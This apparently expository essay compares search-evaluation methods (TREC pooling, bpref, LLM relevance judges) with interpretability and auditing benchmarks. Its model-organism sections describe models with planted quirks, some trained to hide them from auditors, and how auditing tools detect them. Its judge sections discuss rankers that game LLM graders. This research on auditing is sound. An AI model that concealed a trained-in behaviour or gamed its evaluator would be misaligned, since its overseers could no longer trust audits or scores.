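Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) report in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* that the assessors made 86,830 judgements, about 0.3% of the possible total.

Suppose a new system returns ten documents for a topic. Assessors have already judged four of them relevant and three irrelevant. No earlier system found the other three, so nobody has judged them, but two are relevant. The new system's precision should be 0.6, but the benchmark gives it 0.4 because unjudged documents count as irrelevant. An older system that contributed to the pool has five relevant documents in its top ten, so it scores 0.5 and appears better.

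Unjudged documents can lower the new system's precision but never raise it. A researcher whose new system still scores higher can therefore trust the result. But researchers may abandon a good idea because it seemed to fail.

### Treating an old system as if it were new

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, tested how much lower a system would score if it had not contributed to the benchmark. The test deletes the relevant documents that only this system found, then scores it again. Systems from the same research group often find the same documents, so TREC later used a stricter version that deletes all the relevant documents that only that group found.

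The average change in score was 2.2% for TREC's 1994 collection and 0.5% for its 1996 collection. With the stricter version, it was 0.8% for TREC-8. Changing the assessor can shift scores by about as much, so these collections seemed fair to methods that hadn't helped to build them. Zobel still concluded that the pools had probably missed many relevant documents.

However, if all the contributors work in similar ways, the leave-out test can't detect that the collection is unfair to a different kind of system. The contributors find the same documents, so none of them scores much lower when its own finds are removed.

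### Pools that favour the topic's own words

In 2005, TREC built a collection called AQUAINT from about a million news articles. TREC pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs (a run is one system's results for all the topics). One run came from Sabir Research, which had relevance judgements for the same topics from an older collection. Sabir's system searched for 250 terms that were common in the older relevant documents, rather than relying on the words in each topic.

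Sabir's run had only an average score, but it found 405 relevant documents that none of the other 49 runs contributed. If it had not been in the pool, its MAP would have been 0.20 instead of 0.27.

Researchers then found that, on average, a word from a topic's title appeared in 59% of the topic's known relevant documents in the older collection and 72% of those in AQUAINT. Among the relevant documents that only Sabir had found, the average was 53%. The topics were the same and both collections were mainly news, so AQUAINT's pool had probably missed many relevant documents that used other words.

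The likely cause was the size of the collection. Most search systems rank documents containing the topic's words first. A larger collection has more of these documents, and eventually they fill the whole pool if its depth is fixed. Slides from CLEF, a European counterpart of TREC, call this a "swell" of relevant documents containing topic words.

TREC's web collections of 2004 and 2005 were about 25 times as large as AQUAINT, and a typical title word appeared in nearly 90% of their known relevant documents. Yet the leave-out test gave an average change of only 3.9% for the 2005 collection, because the contributing systems all tended to look for title words. The high percentage for title words doesn't prove bias by itself, since it was 85% in a much smaller web collection with no sign of missing judgements.

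### Correcting for unjudged documents

One remedy is to ignore unjudged documents instead of counting them as irrelevant. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed bpref for this purpose. It penalises a system each time it ranks a document that assessors judged irrelevant above one that they judged relevant:

$$bpref = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1-\frac{n_r}{R}\right)$$

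Here $R$ is the number of known relevant documents, and the sum covers those the system returned. For each such document $r$, $n_r$ is the number of documents judged irrelevant that are ranked above it, capped at $R$.

In the earlier example, suppose the topic has five known relevant documents. The new system's results are, in order, relevant, unjudged, irrelevant, relevant, unjudged, relevant, irrelevant, relevant, unjudged and irrelevant. The older system's results alternate between relevant and irrelevant, starting with a relevant one. The new system's bpref is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6)/5 = 0.64.

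| Score | New system | Older system |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| bpref | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Precision at 10 with complete judgements | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Of the three scores the benchmark can compute, only bpref ranks the new system first. Bpref gives the system no credit for the two relevant documents that nobody has judged, but those documents no longer count against it.

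To test bpref, Buckley and Voorhees deleted judgements at random from three TREC collections. The ranking of systems by bpref stayed close to the original (tau above 0.9) until only about a quarter of the judgements remained in TREC-8, or about half in the noisiest collection. MAP rankings changed sooner.

Pools do not miss documents at random, though. Bpref is valid if relevant and irrelevant documents at a given rank are equally likely to be in the pool. Buckley and Voorhees warned that a sufficiently novel system might break this assumption, because it retrieves documents for different reasons. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* (2007), Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues used the biased judgements to build an unbiased set automatically. This was more accurate than bpref, especially when the judgements were numerous but strongly biased against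 some systems.

Another remedy is to change which documents assessors see. For its 2006 web collection, TREC had assessors judge a shallow pool and then a random sample of further documents. In *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2007) reports that systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool, and distinguishes sparse judgements from biased ones. Judging more documents of the kind that existing systems already find makes the judgements less sparse but may not reduce the bias.

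### Can a 1999 collection judge neural systems?

Neural search systems can match a query to documents that express the same idea in different words, so evaluating them with an old pool might be unfair. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) discusses this concern.

Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin tested this on TREC-8. They pooled the top 50 documents from three neural runs, two keyword-based runs and 52 runs from 1999 that had not contributed to the original pool. TREC assessors judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 relevant ones. Adding these judgements barely changed the ranking of all 134 runs by MAP (tau = 0.993). Tau depends little on the neural runs, because most pairs of runs consist of two old ones, but none of the three moved by more than one place.

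The changes were larger than average on a few topics. On one topic, where most automatic systems did very badly, a neural run rose 53 places after assessors found four more relevant documents, though its average precision rose only from 0.002 to 0.019.

Voorhees and colleagues attribute the collection's quality to its deep pool and the variety of systems that contributed. Of the 4,728 relevant documents, 1,131 had been found only by runs that people had helped to produce, for example by rewriting queries. When the researchers deleted those documents and rebuilt the pool with the neural runs, the new pool recovered fewer than 100 of them. Tau still remained at 0.98, mainly because the automatic systems had never ranked the lost documents in their top 100.

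The neural systems in this test were fairly weak. Their developers had trained them on a different collection, and two of the three scored below an ordinary keyword system. A stronger system might find more unjudged relevant documents, but Voorhees and colleagues think it is unlikely to find enough to change the results, because it would have to rank those documents above most of the known relevant ones on many topics. They limit their conclusion to collections with deep, varied pools, while the 2020 paper was about shallow ones.

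### When a language model judges relevance

Pools miss documents because human judgement is expensive. A language model could judge any document a new system returns, so evaluators would no longer need to treat unjudged documents as irrelevant.

*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) released an open-source version of a method developed at Microsoft Bing. A language model grades how well a passage answers a query, on a scale from 0 to 3. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) reproduces the instructions, in which 0 means that the passage has nothing to do with the query and 1 means that it seems related but doesn't answer it.

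In 2024 TREC used UMBRELA, whose judgements ranked 77 runs in much the same order as human judgements did but were more lenient. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* reports that, on 27 topics with an average of 332 passages in the pool, human assessors gave one of the top two grades to about 84 passages per topic and UMBRELA gave one to about 110. On other topics, assessors had about 40% fewer passages to judge after UMBRELA filtered the pool.

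Leniency alone may not change the ranking of systems, but a bias that depends on a passage's wording or source can. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that several language models overrated passages, and that their judgements changed with a passage's length even when its meaning did not. Repeating the query's words in a passage also strongly influenced their judgements. A language model used as a judge may therefore bring back the preference for topic words that made AQUAINT's pool unfair.

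The most serious objection is that search systems also use language models to rank documents. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, argue that UMBRELA is just another possible ranking method. If a search system ranks documents by UMBRELA's grades, the benchmark compares those grades with themselves. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) illustrates this with BM25, a standard keyword formula. If everyone agreed to call BM25's top ten documents relevant, BM25 would have perfect precision at 10 even if its results were poor.

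Clarke and Dietz built a run for TREC's 2024 task with the same procedure that had produced the automatic judgements. *Judging the Judges* (2025) reports that the run did consistently better under the automatic judgements than under the human ones.

Ranking with UMBRELA can still be useful. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* also used it to rerank the results that teams had submitted, and the results improved according to human assessors. UMBRELA's own judgements could not have shown how large the improvement was. The paper recommends against evaluating a system with a procedure that the system may contain, or with a closely related one.

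That advice is hard to follow when many systems use similar models. A developer may also train a ranker on labels from a language model. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes how such a ranker can learn to return whatever the model would label relevant, which amplifies the model's biases. Clarke and Dietz cite an experiment in which language-model judges favoured rankers based on language models.

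The size of the problem in practice is less certain. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many researchers have warned about circularity but few have measured it. Rankers based on language models could also score highly because they are better, and researchers need human judgements of the same results to find out. UMBRELA's agreement with assessors on 77 runs is good evidence that it could rank those runs, but the agreement may not last once developers optimise their systems for UMBRELA.

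### Planted behaviours that are unusually easy to find

Model organisms are models with planted behaviours, such as those in AuditBench. Training them may leave traces that a naturally occurring behaviour would not.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the original models. They ran each pair on $N$ = 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five positions:

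$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{organism}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

They then translated the difference into words, and also added it to the organism's activations while the organism answered ordinary requests. Training on lists of numbers had given one organism a preference for cats. Its difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

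An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to the models identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to activations did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When all the training examples concern cake, the model can reduce its error by representing cake all the time. Removing the trace made all three tested models worse at predicting their training documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training on many kinds of conversation left little or no trace. A tool that relies on the trace would therefore look far better on these organisms than on a model that picked up a fault during broad training.

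Minder and colleagues recommended mixing unrelated documents into the training data. In their tests, even one unrelated document for every ten about the planted behaviour made the trace much weaker, but one model then learned the planted facts less well.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines when discussing military matters, in two small language models. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each method. AuditBench did not include this control, so some of its models may have been easier to audit simply because they showed their behaviour more often.

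Even with this control, the success of tools that read or change activations varied widely with the training method. The ranking of these methods also changed between quirks, tools and language models. Activation oracles and steering usually did worst or nearly worst on organisms made by the most realistic method, which planted the quirk in the data for one stage of the model's original training. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so the results were not just luck. However, the researchers checked this only for a quirk that was hard to detect anyway.

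Organisms that had learned a quirk from another organism were even harder to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues trained each student, a fresh model, on conversations produced by an organism built from a different base model. Activation oracles led to the right answer 16% of the time for these students, compared with 41% for the original organisms, possibly because the students learn only from another model's ordinary-sounding answers and never see the artificial documents that leave such clear traces.

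Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data was less reliable than Minder and colleagues' results had suggested. In eight comparisons, it made activation oracles substantially less successful in two and more successful in two, and made little difference in the other four. The models they tested had only about a billion parameters, so larger models and more harmful behaviours might give different results.

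Training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some released organisms had lost general abilities. They retrained 80 organisms from one collection by a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the organisms whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. In Szablewski and colleagues' collection, success with the logit lens correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. These are only correlations, and the training method may have affected both general abilities and the logit lens's success, but they suggest that an organism can be too damaged for a fair test.

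Wang and colleagues therefore propose checking that an organism keeps its general abilities and that its answers and activations look natural. They also propose averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

A smaller $q$ brings the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behaviour.

Such checks can introduce bias. Wang and colleagues use Minder and colleagues' method to measure whether activations look natural, so a benchmark that kept only the organisms that passed would exclude the cases where that method works. Sheshadri and colleagues trained AuditBench's models not to admit their behaviour because models that confess freely are "trivially detected". This makes ordinary conversation look less useful than it would be on models that do confess. Both choices are reasonable if real faults leave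 no obvious trace and real models conceal them, but a benchmark built this way can't show whether that is true.

Pooling is only a partial parallel here, because it can lead to errors about which documents are relevant, whereas a model organism's planted behaviour is known. However, the organisms may not resemble the models that people want to audit. Variety is the remedy that carries over best. TREC-8 lasted because very different systems, including ones with human help, had contributed to it, and Szablewski and colleagues recommend a similar range of training methods for organisms.

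Researchers could also adapt the leave-out test by dropping every model organism made by one training method, ranking the tools again and checking whether the order changes. As in search, the test would miss any bias that all the training methods share. The bpref measure wouldn't help, because no judgements are missing.

### Targets that existing tools can name

A benchmark may also favour some tools through its choice of targets. In some of Minder and colleagues' model organisms, the target was a single word, such as "smile", "leaf" or "gold". A tool that translates activations into words has an advantage when the right answer is a word. It may do much worse on a behaviour with no characteristic vocabulary, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on.

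The grades in the same study distinguish naming a subject from understanding a behaviour. For organisms trained on false facts, recognising the subject as baking was enough for a grade of 2 out of 5. Higher grades required specific facts, such as an instruction to bake at 450 degrees. Across all the organisms, the agent with activation differences and five prompts reached a grade of 2 for 91% but a grade of 4 for only 30%.

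This closely resembles AQUAINT's bias towards documents containing the title words, because in both cases easy targets displace the others. The bias is harder to correct in interpretability because an assessor can recognise a relevant document that lacks the title words, whereas no one has a list of the concepts that today's tools miss.

Soboroff's random sample suggests that researchers could remedy this by choosing targets without using the tools under test. CHIVE comes close to this by looking for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses instead of its activations. But this could favour methods that read text, since every target has to be visible in the text. Researchers could reduce this bias by adding targets from other sources, such as faults that users report.

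In an auditing game, an agent may correctly report a fault that nobody planted, but the usual scoring gives no credit for the report and may count it as a wrong guess. Benchmark designers could follow the idea behind bpref and set such reports aside as unjudged, or they could test them by experiment and add the correct ones to the list of right answers.

### When similar models describe and score features

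Automated interpretability most closely resembles a search system that evaluates its own results, because the same language model, or a similar one, often both writes and tests the descriptions. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object that this replaces one black box with another. The descriptions depend on the model that writes them, its instructions and the texts it sees.

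However, the circularity is weaker than in search, where UMBRELA's grade for a passage is treated as the right answer. When a model uses a description to predict where a feature is active, the prediction is checked against the feature's recorded activity, so the model can't raise its score just by approving of its own description.

Similar models may still interpret descriptions in the same way as each other but differently from people. If one copy of a model writes a vague description and another copy interprets it in the same way, the score will be high even though the description would not help a person. Testing the descriptions with a different model would reveal part of this problem, and having people test a sample would reveal more.

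Scores that depend on a model's judgement are closer to the search case. In Minder and colleagues' study, one language model proposed what a model organism had learned and another graded the proposal. The researchers tried two models as the agent and three as the grader, from different companies, and found no clear difference in the grades. That is reassuring, but these graders could compare each proposal with a description of the true training objective. Models that rate whether a steered answer contains a concept have only the concept's label to go by, and that label may be wrong.

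Another approach is to write descriptions without a language model. WeightLens, one of Golimblevskaia and colleagues' methods, calculates from a model's weights which words should activate a feature most strongly. It then runs the model on those words and keeps the ones that activate the feature. For features that respond to particular words regardless of context, these descriptions scored as well as or better than descriptions from existing methods.

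WeightLens writes feature descriptions without a language model, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues still used one as a judge to score them. It also works best for single-word features, which Heap and colleagues found even in random networks. The guardrail from search, keeping the judge separate from the system, is therefore easiest to apply to the features that reveal least about what a model has learned.

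## What do shared evaluation campaigns do for a research field?

Keeping the judge separate from the systems under test is easier when an outside organisation runs the test. NIST, the US standards institute, has run such tests through TREC, its evaluation campaign for search systems, since 1992. TREC gave researchers common data and comparable scores, but for years afterwards the improvements they published added up to little overall progress. Interpretability researchers now share some benchmarks too, though they mostly set the tasks and compute the scores themselves.

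### How TREC works

TREC runs several tracks each year. A track is a search task with its own documents, topics and scores. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, describe the yearly cycle:

1. In November, researchers propose tracks for the following year, and a committee chooses among them in December.
2. NIST and the track's organisers find or build a set of documents, which participants receive around March.
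3. Participants receive the topics in May or June and usually have six to eight weeks to submit their results. This leaves them little time to adapt their systems to the topics.
4. Assessors judge a pool of documents from the submitted results, and NIST or the track's organisers compute the scores.
5. In November, the participants meet to discuss what worked and what didn't.

Most of NIST's assessors are retired intelligence analysts, but some tracks need other experts. Hersh, who had earlier compared laboratory and user experiments, obtained a grant to hire specialists for a genomics track.

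### What researchers gain from a common host

The most obvious gain was larger test collections. Before TREC, the largest in common use had about 12,000 documents, and TREC's first had about 750,000. In the late 1980s, the search researcher Gerard Salton tried to persuade DIALOG, a commercial search service, to adopt his ranking methods, but DIALOG was reluctant because nobody had tested them on a large collection. According to NIST, building such a collection cost more than any single research team could afford.

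Participants were also scored by NIST, which had no search engine of its own to promote. Its 2026 *Call for Participation* says that NIST publishes every result it receives, with the name of the organisation that submitted it, so a team can't hide a bad result after submitting it. The call also forbids participants to use TREC results in advertising. Rowe and colleagues say that participants discussed their failures openly, which is uncommon even among academics. A researcher at a search company told them that these discussions had saved him from pursuing several ideas that others had already found unpromising.

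NIST's neutrality applies more to the scoring than to the choice of tasks, because outside researchers propose and coordinate most tracks, and their own universities may compete. Several coordinators of the 2026 tracks work at the University of Waterloo or Johns Hopkins University, and both universities had teams in TREC 2025.

TREC also lets researchers study the metrics themselves. Once dozens of teams have run their systems on the same topics, anyone can change the assessors, the topics or the formula and see whether the ranking of systems changes. Voorhees's experiment with different assessors and Zobel's leave-out test both used results that teams had submitted to TREC. Rowe and colleagues list five of the most cited papers by NIST authors, and all five are about how to evaluate search systems. In *Further Analysis of Whether Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results*, a paper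 in TREC's own proceedings, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) question whether TREC's kind of test predicts success for real searchers.

### Why user studies were hard to share

From 1994 to 2002, TREC had an interactive track for testing search systems with people, but it never attracted more than 11 groups. Eight groups took part in 1998, compared with 42 in the ad hoc track, the standard test of ranking documents for new topics. Only six took part in each of the interactive track's last three years, while TREC as a whole grew from 69 groups to 93.

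NIST could give every team the same documents, topics and judgements, but not the same searchers. Suppose two universities each test their own system with 24 local people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. The difference between the two averages would have to be nearly 0.09 to be statistically significant. The gain in Hersh and colleagues' experiment was only 0.06. A single university can reduce the problem by having each person use both systems, but that is much harder when the systems and searchers are at different universities.

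User studies also produce less that other researchers can reuse. Researchers can score a new ranking method against relevance judgements from 1999, but they have to recruit participants again to find out how well people search with it. Rowe and colleagues add that the interactive track's score varied with the task, for example between finding one answer and finding many. This made it harder to follow progress from year to year.

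In 2026, TREC started a track on user simulation, in which programs imitate searchers. NIST describes simulation as an alternative to expensive user studies, but says researchers have no standard way to validate the simulators. One aim of the track is to work out when a simulator is "good enough". Interpretability researchers face the same question when they replace human auditors with AI agents.

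### Was TREC worth its cost?

NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate the economic value of TREC from 1991 to 2009. Rowe and colleagues first considered asking researchers what they would have spent without TREC, but few could say. They decided to ask how much value TREC had added to their organisation's research, using a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount, $Y$, which they calculated as

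$$Y = X\,(M + N R V P)$$

Here $X$ is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. $M$ is the fee for joining a consortium that distributes language data, which is about \$200,000 for a company. $N$ is the number of search researchers in the organisation, $R$ is the share of them whose work the respondent knew, and $V$ is the yearly cost of one researcher, about \$146,000. The percentage $P$ started at 50% and rose or fell with each answer.

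For example, a respondent who knew all ten researchers at a company that had used TREC for five years would first be asked whether TREC had contributed at least \$4.7 million. The amount would then fall to \$2.8 million after a "no" or rise to \$6.1 million after a "yes".

The survey had 93 respondents in the United States. After discounting by 7% a year, Rowe and colleagues estimated TREC's costs at \$15.9 million. They estimated its benefits at \$53.3 million for the organisations that responded, or \$80.7 million when extrapolated to others in the country. Each dollar spent on TREC therefore produced an estimated \$3.35 to \$5.07 in benefits.

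These figures are rough. Rowe and colleagues recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and a professional society for search research, so people who had found TREC useful were probably more likely to answer. Rowe and colleagues also acknowledge that the first amount people see can influence their final answer. The costs include participants' fees and travel but not their time.

The ratio also counts benefits to researchers, not to people who use search engines. Respondents guessed that finding information on the web took about half as long in 2009 as in 1999, and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. Rowe and colleagues left this estimate out of the ratio because it was too uncertain. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that researchers valued TREC at more than it cost, but little evidence about whether higher TREC scores made search engines more useful.

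At least one TREC idea reached the public when Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, built the search engine Inktomi around a formula from a TREC paper. But Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections no longer kept up in size with those used by search companies.

### A decade of gains that did not add up

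Most TREC systems had improved significantly by 1997, according to an analysis cited by Rowe and colleagues in which researchers ran successive versions of the systems on the original 1992 collection. Soboroff, who chairs TREC's programme committee, says that participants have doubled the number of useful documents found per search since the campaign began.

Progress was much harder to find afterwards. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected results on TREC data from papers at two major conferences, one from 1998 to 2008 and the other from 2004 to 2008. They found little evidence that search systems had become better at this task over the decade, even though dozens of experiments had reported improvements, many of them statistically significant.

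The main problem was weak baselines. Researchers often compared a new method with a system that scored below the median of those originally submitted to TREC. Only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system from the original campaign.

Suppose the median system at TREC scored 0.25 and the best scored 0.32. One researcher improves a system from 0.20 to 0.23, and another improves a different system from 0.21 to 0.24. Both can truthfully report a significant gain of about 15%, but neither has reached the median. If the two methods fix the same weakness, a system that combines them may still score below the median.

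The flat results may also reflect the limits of the methods of the time. But that would not justify the weak baselines, since the better scores were already public.

TREC ran its ad hoc track for the last time in 1999, so many of the papers came from researchers who used its data afterward, choosing their own baselines and scoring their own systems. The shared data let Armstrong and colleagues detect the problem but had not prevented it. Lin (2018) says that search researchers were still choosing convenient comparisons almost ten years later. In language processing, by contrast, authors usually copied the best earlier results into their own tables, which made a weak baseline easier to notice.

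SAE developers could also fall into the habit of comparing a new design with a poorly tuned version of an old one. The new design may score higher without improving on the best SAE available, and a fixed set of published scores would help readers notice this.

### Do campaigns narrow a field?

A popular benchmark draws researchers towards the tasks it contains. In *MIB*, a paper that introduces an interpretability benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) call any benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". They warn that researchers who keep studying the same tasks may get better at those tasks and little else. They therefore chose two tasks that had been studied heavily in interpretability research and two that had not.

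TREC's organisers keep changing its tasks, and it has had about 70 tracks, on subjects from spam to chemistry patents. In *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, Soboroff and Awad (2026) describe tracks as incubators for new research areas, where the first year often defines the problem. Some tracks became separate campaigns, including CLEF in Europe and TRECVID for video. Of the 93 American respondents to the economic survey, 44 had also used TREC collections for tasks that TREC had never studied.

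This answers the worry about subject matter well but is less convincing about methods, because the interactive track drew few groups in years when tracks with reusable judgements drew dozens. The rules also favour ideas that already have support, since a new track needs a volunteer coordinator and enough interested researchers. The committee generally has to end an existing track to make room for it.

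### TREC today

In 2025, 73 groups from 23 countries took part in ten tracks. The most popular track, on retrieval-augmented generation, had 23 groups. Assessors score the written answers by listing the facts or questions that a good answer should cover, then checking which ones each answer covers and whether its citations support what it says.

This takes a lot of work, and researchers can't easily reuse the results because a new system will write different sentences. The score also ignores how well an answer is organised. Soboroff and Awad point out that shuffling an answer's sentences would not change its score.

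TREC's 2026 programme has seven tracks, including AutoJudge, which tests language models as assessors. Participants submit automatic judgements of other tracks' results before the human judgements are available, which guards against a judge having memorised the answers. The organisers then rank the automatic judges by how well they agree with people.

NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) requires anyone who wants to use an automatic score to explain how they will validate it, and a correlation with earlier TREC rankings is not enough. The rule addresses a weakness in much of the evidence on automatic judges, since a judge that ranks old systems correctly may still fail on new ones.

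NIST is a less secure host than it was. It told organisers to plan their 2027 relevance judgements without relying on its resources, because it could not predict so far ahead what it would have available. According to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), the institute had lost more than 700 jobs since 2025. Search researchers also have other campaigns. NTCIR's *The 19th NII Testbeds and Community for Information Access Research* announces a meeting in Tokyo in December 2026, and CLEF's *Call for Lab Proposals* for 2026 invites proposals for competitions and for workshops on evaluation methods and metrics.

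### Benchmarks that interpretability researchers run themselves

SAEBench's developers run the benchmark themselves. They chose the measures, trained the SAEs and published the scores online. Other researchers can score their own SAEs with the same code and email the team to suggest new measures.

Its early history shows why someone has to maintain a benchmark. In the first version, from December 2024, SAEs with the original ReLU design showed less feature absorption than other designs. Absorption leaves arbitrary gaps in when a feature is active. After Karvonen and colleagues improved how they trained these SAEs, the ReLU design showed the most absorption. They believe the earlier result came from the many features that were never active. They corrected the finding within three months, but the first version could have misled anyone who had used it to choose a design.

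The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB) covers more kinds of method and tests them more strictly. Its 23 developers, from universities and other research organisations, set the tasks. Anyone can submit a method, and the benchmark scores it on examples the method's inventors have never seen.

One part of MIB concerns circuits, the parts of a model and the connections between them that carry out a task. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, MIB replaces the activity of everything outside it with activity from a different input. If the circuit really does the work, the model should still prefer the right answer. The score, called faithfulness, is

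$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the one that fits the other input. $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all its activity replaced. If the three preferences are 4, 5 and −5, then $f$ is (4 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 0.9.

MIB calculates faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and combines the results into two scores. CPR is the average faithfulness, and higher is better. CMD is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better.

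CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size and another's have a faithfulness of 1, the first method has a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, while the second has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. The first does better on CPR because its circuits leave out parts of the model that work against the right answer. The second does better on CMD because its circuits behave just like the full model, which is more useful to someone trying to explain a mistake.

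The other part of MIB tests claims about where a model stores a piece of information. Suppose a researcher thinks certain features record whether an addition requires carrying a one. MIB gives the model 17 + 25 but sets those features to the values they have for 30 + 47, which needs no carrying. If the researcher is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of cases in which the answer changes as predicted.

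Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better in this test than the individual numbers in a model's activations. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the activations from labelled examples.

### The BlackboxNLP competition

In 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition using MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams submitted a total of ten methods. TREC had more than 20 teams in its first year.

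Three teams worked on circuits, and most of their methods matched or beat the earlier ones. One team averaged the scores from several circuit-finding methods, which worked best on CPR. Another removed connections whose effect changed direction between samples of the data, and did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues declared no overall winner because the best method depended on the metric.

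The fourth team extended DAS with non-linear functions. In a test of whether researchers could change the country that the model Llama 3.1 associates with a city, the average score rose from 58% to 70%. But Arad and colleagues cautioned that part of the gain could come from the method instead of the model, because flexible functions may be able to find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't use. They called for more controls to rule this out.

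The competition also shows how small this field is. Arad and Belinkov, two of the eight organisers, co-authored one of the three circuit entries. Two of the four teams shared eight of their nine members. Software computes the scores on private data, so the organisers had little opportunity to favour anyone in the scoring. But several of them had helped choose MIB's tasks and metrics, so a team with no connection to the benchmark may have started at a disadvantage.

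### Who pays, and who checks the scores?

TREC has had steady public funding from NIST, with support from the US Department of Defense and other agencies. Running it cost an average of about \$1.5 million a year up to 2009, according to Rowe and colleagues. MIB's developers relied on grants, gifts and fellowships from funders including Open Philanthropy, the European Union, OpenAI, Google and Apple. Teams in the competition had their own funding. For example, the team that averaged several methods thanks the European Research Council and Germany's research foundation in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025).

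AuditBench, the set of 56 models with planted behaviours, is closer to what interpretability researchers want to achieve, because its main score measures whether an investigator finds the behaviour. Its developers chose the behaviours, trained the models and compared the tools themselves.

| Benchmark | Who sets the tasks | Who scores | How researchers have checked the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Track organisers and a committee | NIST or track organisers, with human assessors | Studies of reliability, and user studies with mixed results |
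| SAEBench | Its developers | Anyone, with the published code | Chanin's audit of reliability |
| MIB | Its developers | Software, on private examples | A test on a model with a known circuit |
| AuditBench | Its developers | An AI agent makes guesses and a language model grades them | Comparison of cheaper scores with the agent's success |

The check on MIB is informative but incomplete. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John using a known circuit, then tested whether each method could find that circuit. One method measures each connection's exact effect by replacing connections one at a time. It had the best CMD, 0.02, on the same task in GPT-2, an older language model. But it was worse than random at finding the known circuit in the small model, with an AUROC of 0.28 compared with 0.44.

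Mueller and colleagues gave the method fewer examples because it is slow, and they suggest that this is why it did badly. The method also tests each connection separately, and connections may have different effects in combination. The two results come from different models, so they don't prove that CMD is misleading. Calculating CMD for the model with the known circuit would be a more direct test.

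Finding the right circuit would not show that anyone could use it. Mueller and colleagues say MIB is meant to identify the best methods "in general, regardless of downstream application".

### Would a neutral host help?

Researchers can be frank about the flaws in their own benchmarks. Chanin helped to develop SAEBench and then published a damaging audit of it, and Arad and colleagues questioned the largest gains in their own competition. But such self-criticism is voluntary. A host with no stake in the results could require every team to publish its results, and could compare new methods with the strongest earlier ones instead of letting their inventors choose the baseline.

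An invalid score would still be invalid if a neutral host ran the evaluation. TREC was already an established campaign when Hersh and colleagues found no clear benefit to users from a formula that did much better in laboratory tests. If a host took over today's interpretability benchmarks without changing them, researchers could trust the rankings more but still not know whether the top methods help anyone find a fault.

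To test that, the host would need auditors and would face the same difficulties as TREC's interactive track. Different laboratories would have different auditors, and an auditor who examined the same model twice would remember the answer. AI agents remove both difficulties, since every team can use the same agent and start it afresh each time. But the host would have to show either that tools which help the agent also help people, or that agents will do the auditing in practice.

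## Do alignment metrics predict how models behave after training and release?

Alignment researchers can test some of their proxies more directly than interpretability researchers can, because they can train or release a model and measure how it behaves. The usual score for a reward model predicts results fairly well when developers use the model to choose among finished answers, but less reliably when they use it to train a language model. Forecasts of misbehaviour after release can predict large changes, but they have not been clearly more accurate than assuming that a new model will behave like the previous one.

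### Reward models and their accuracy

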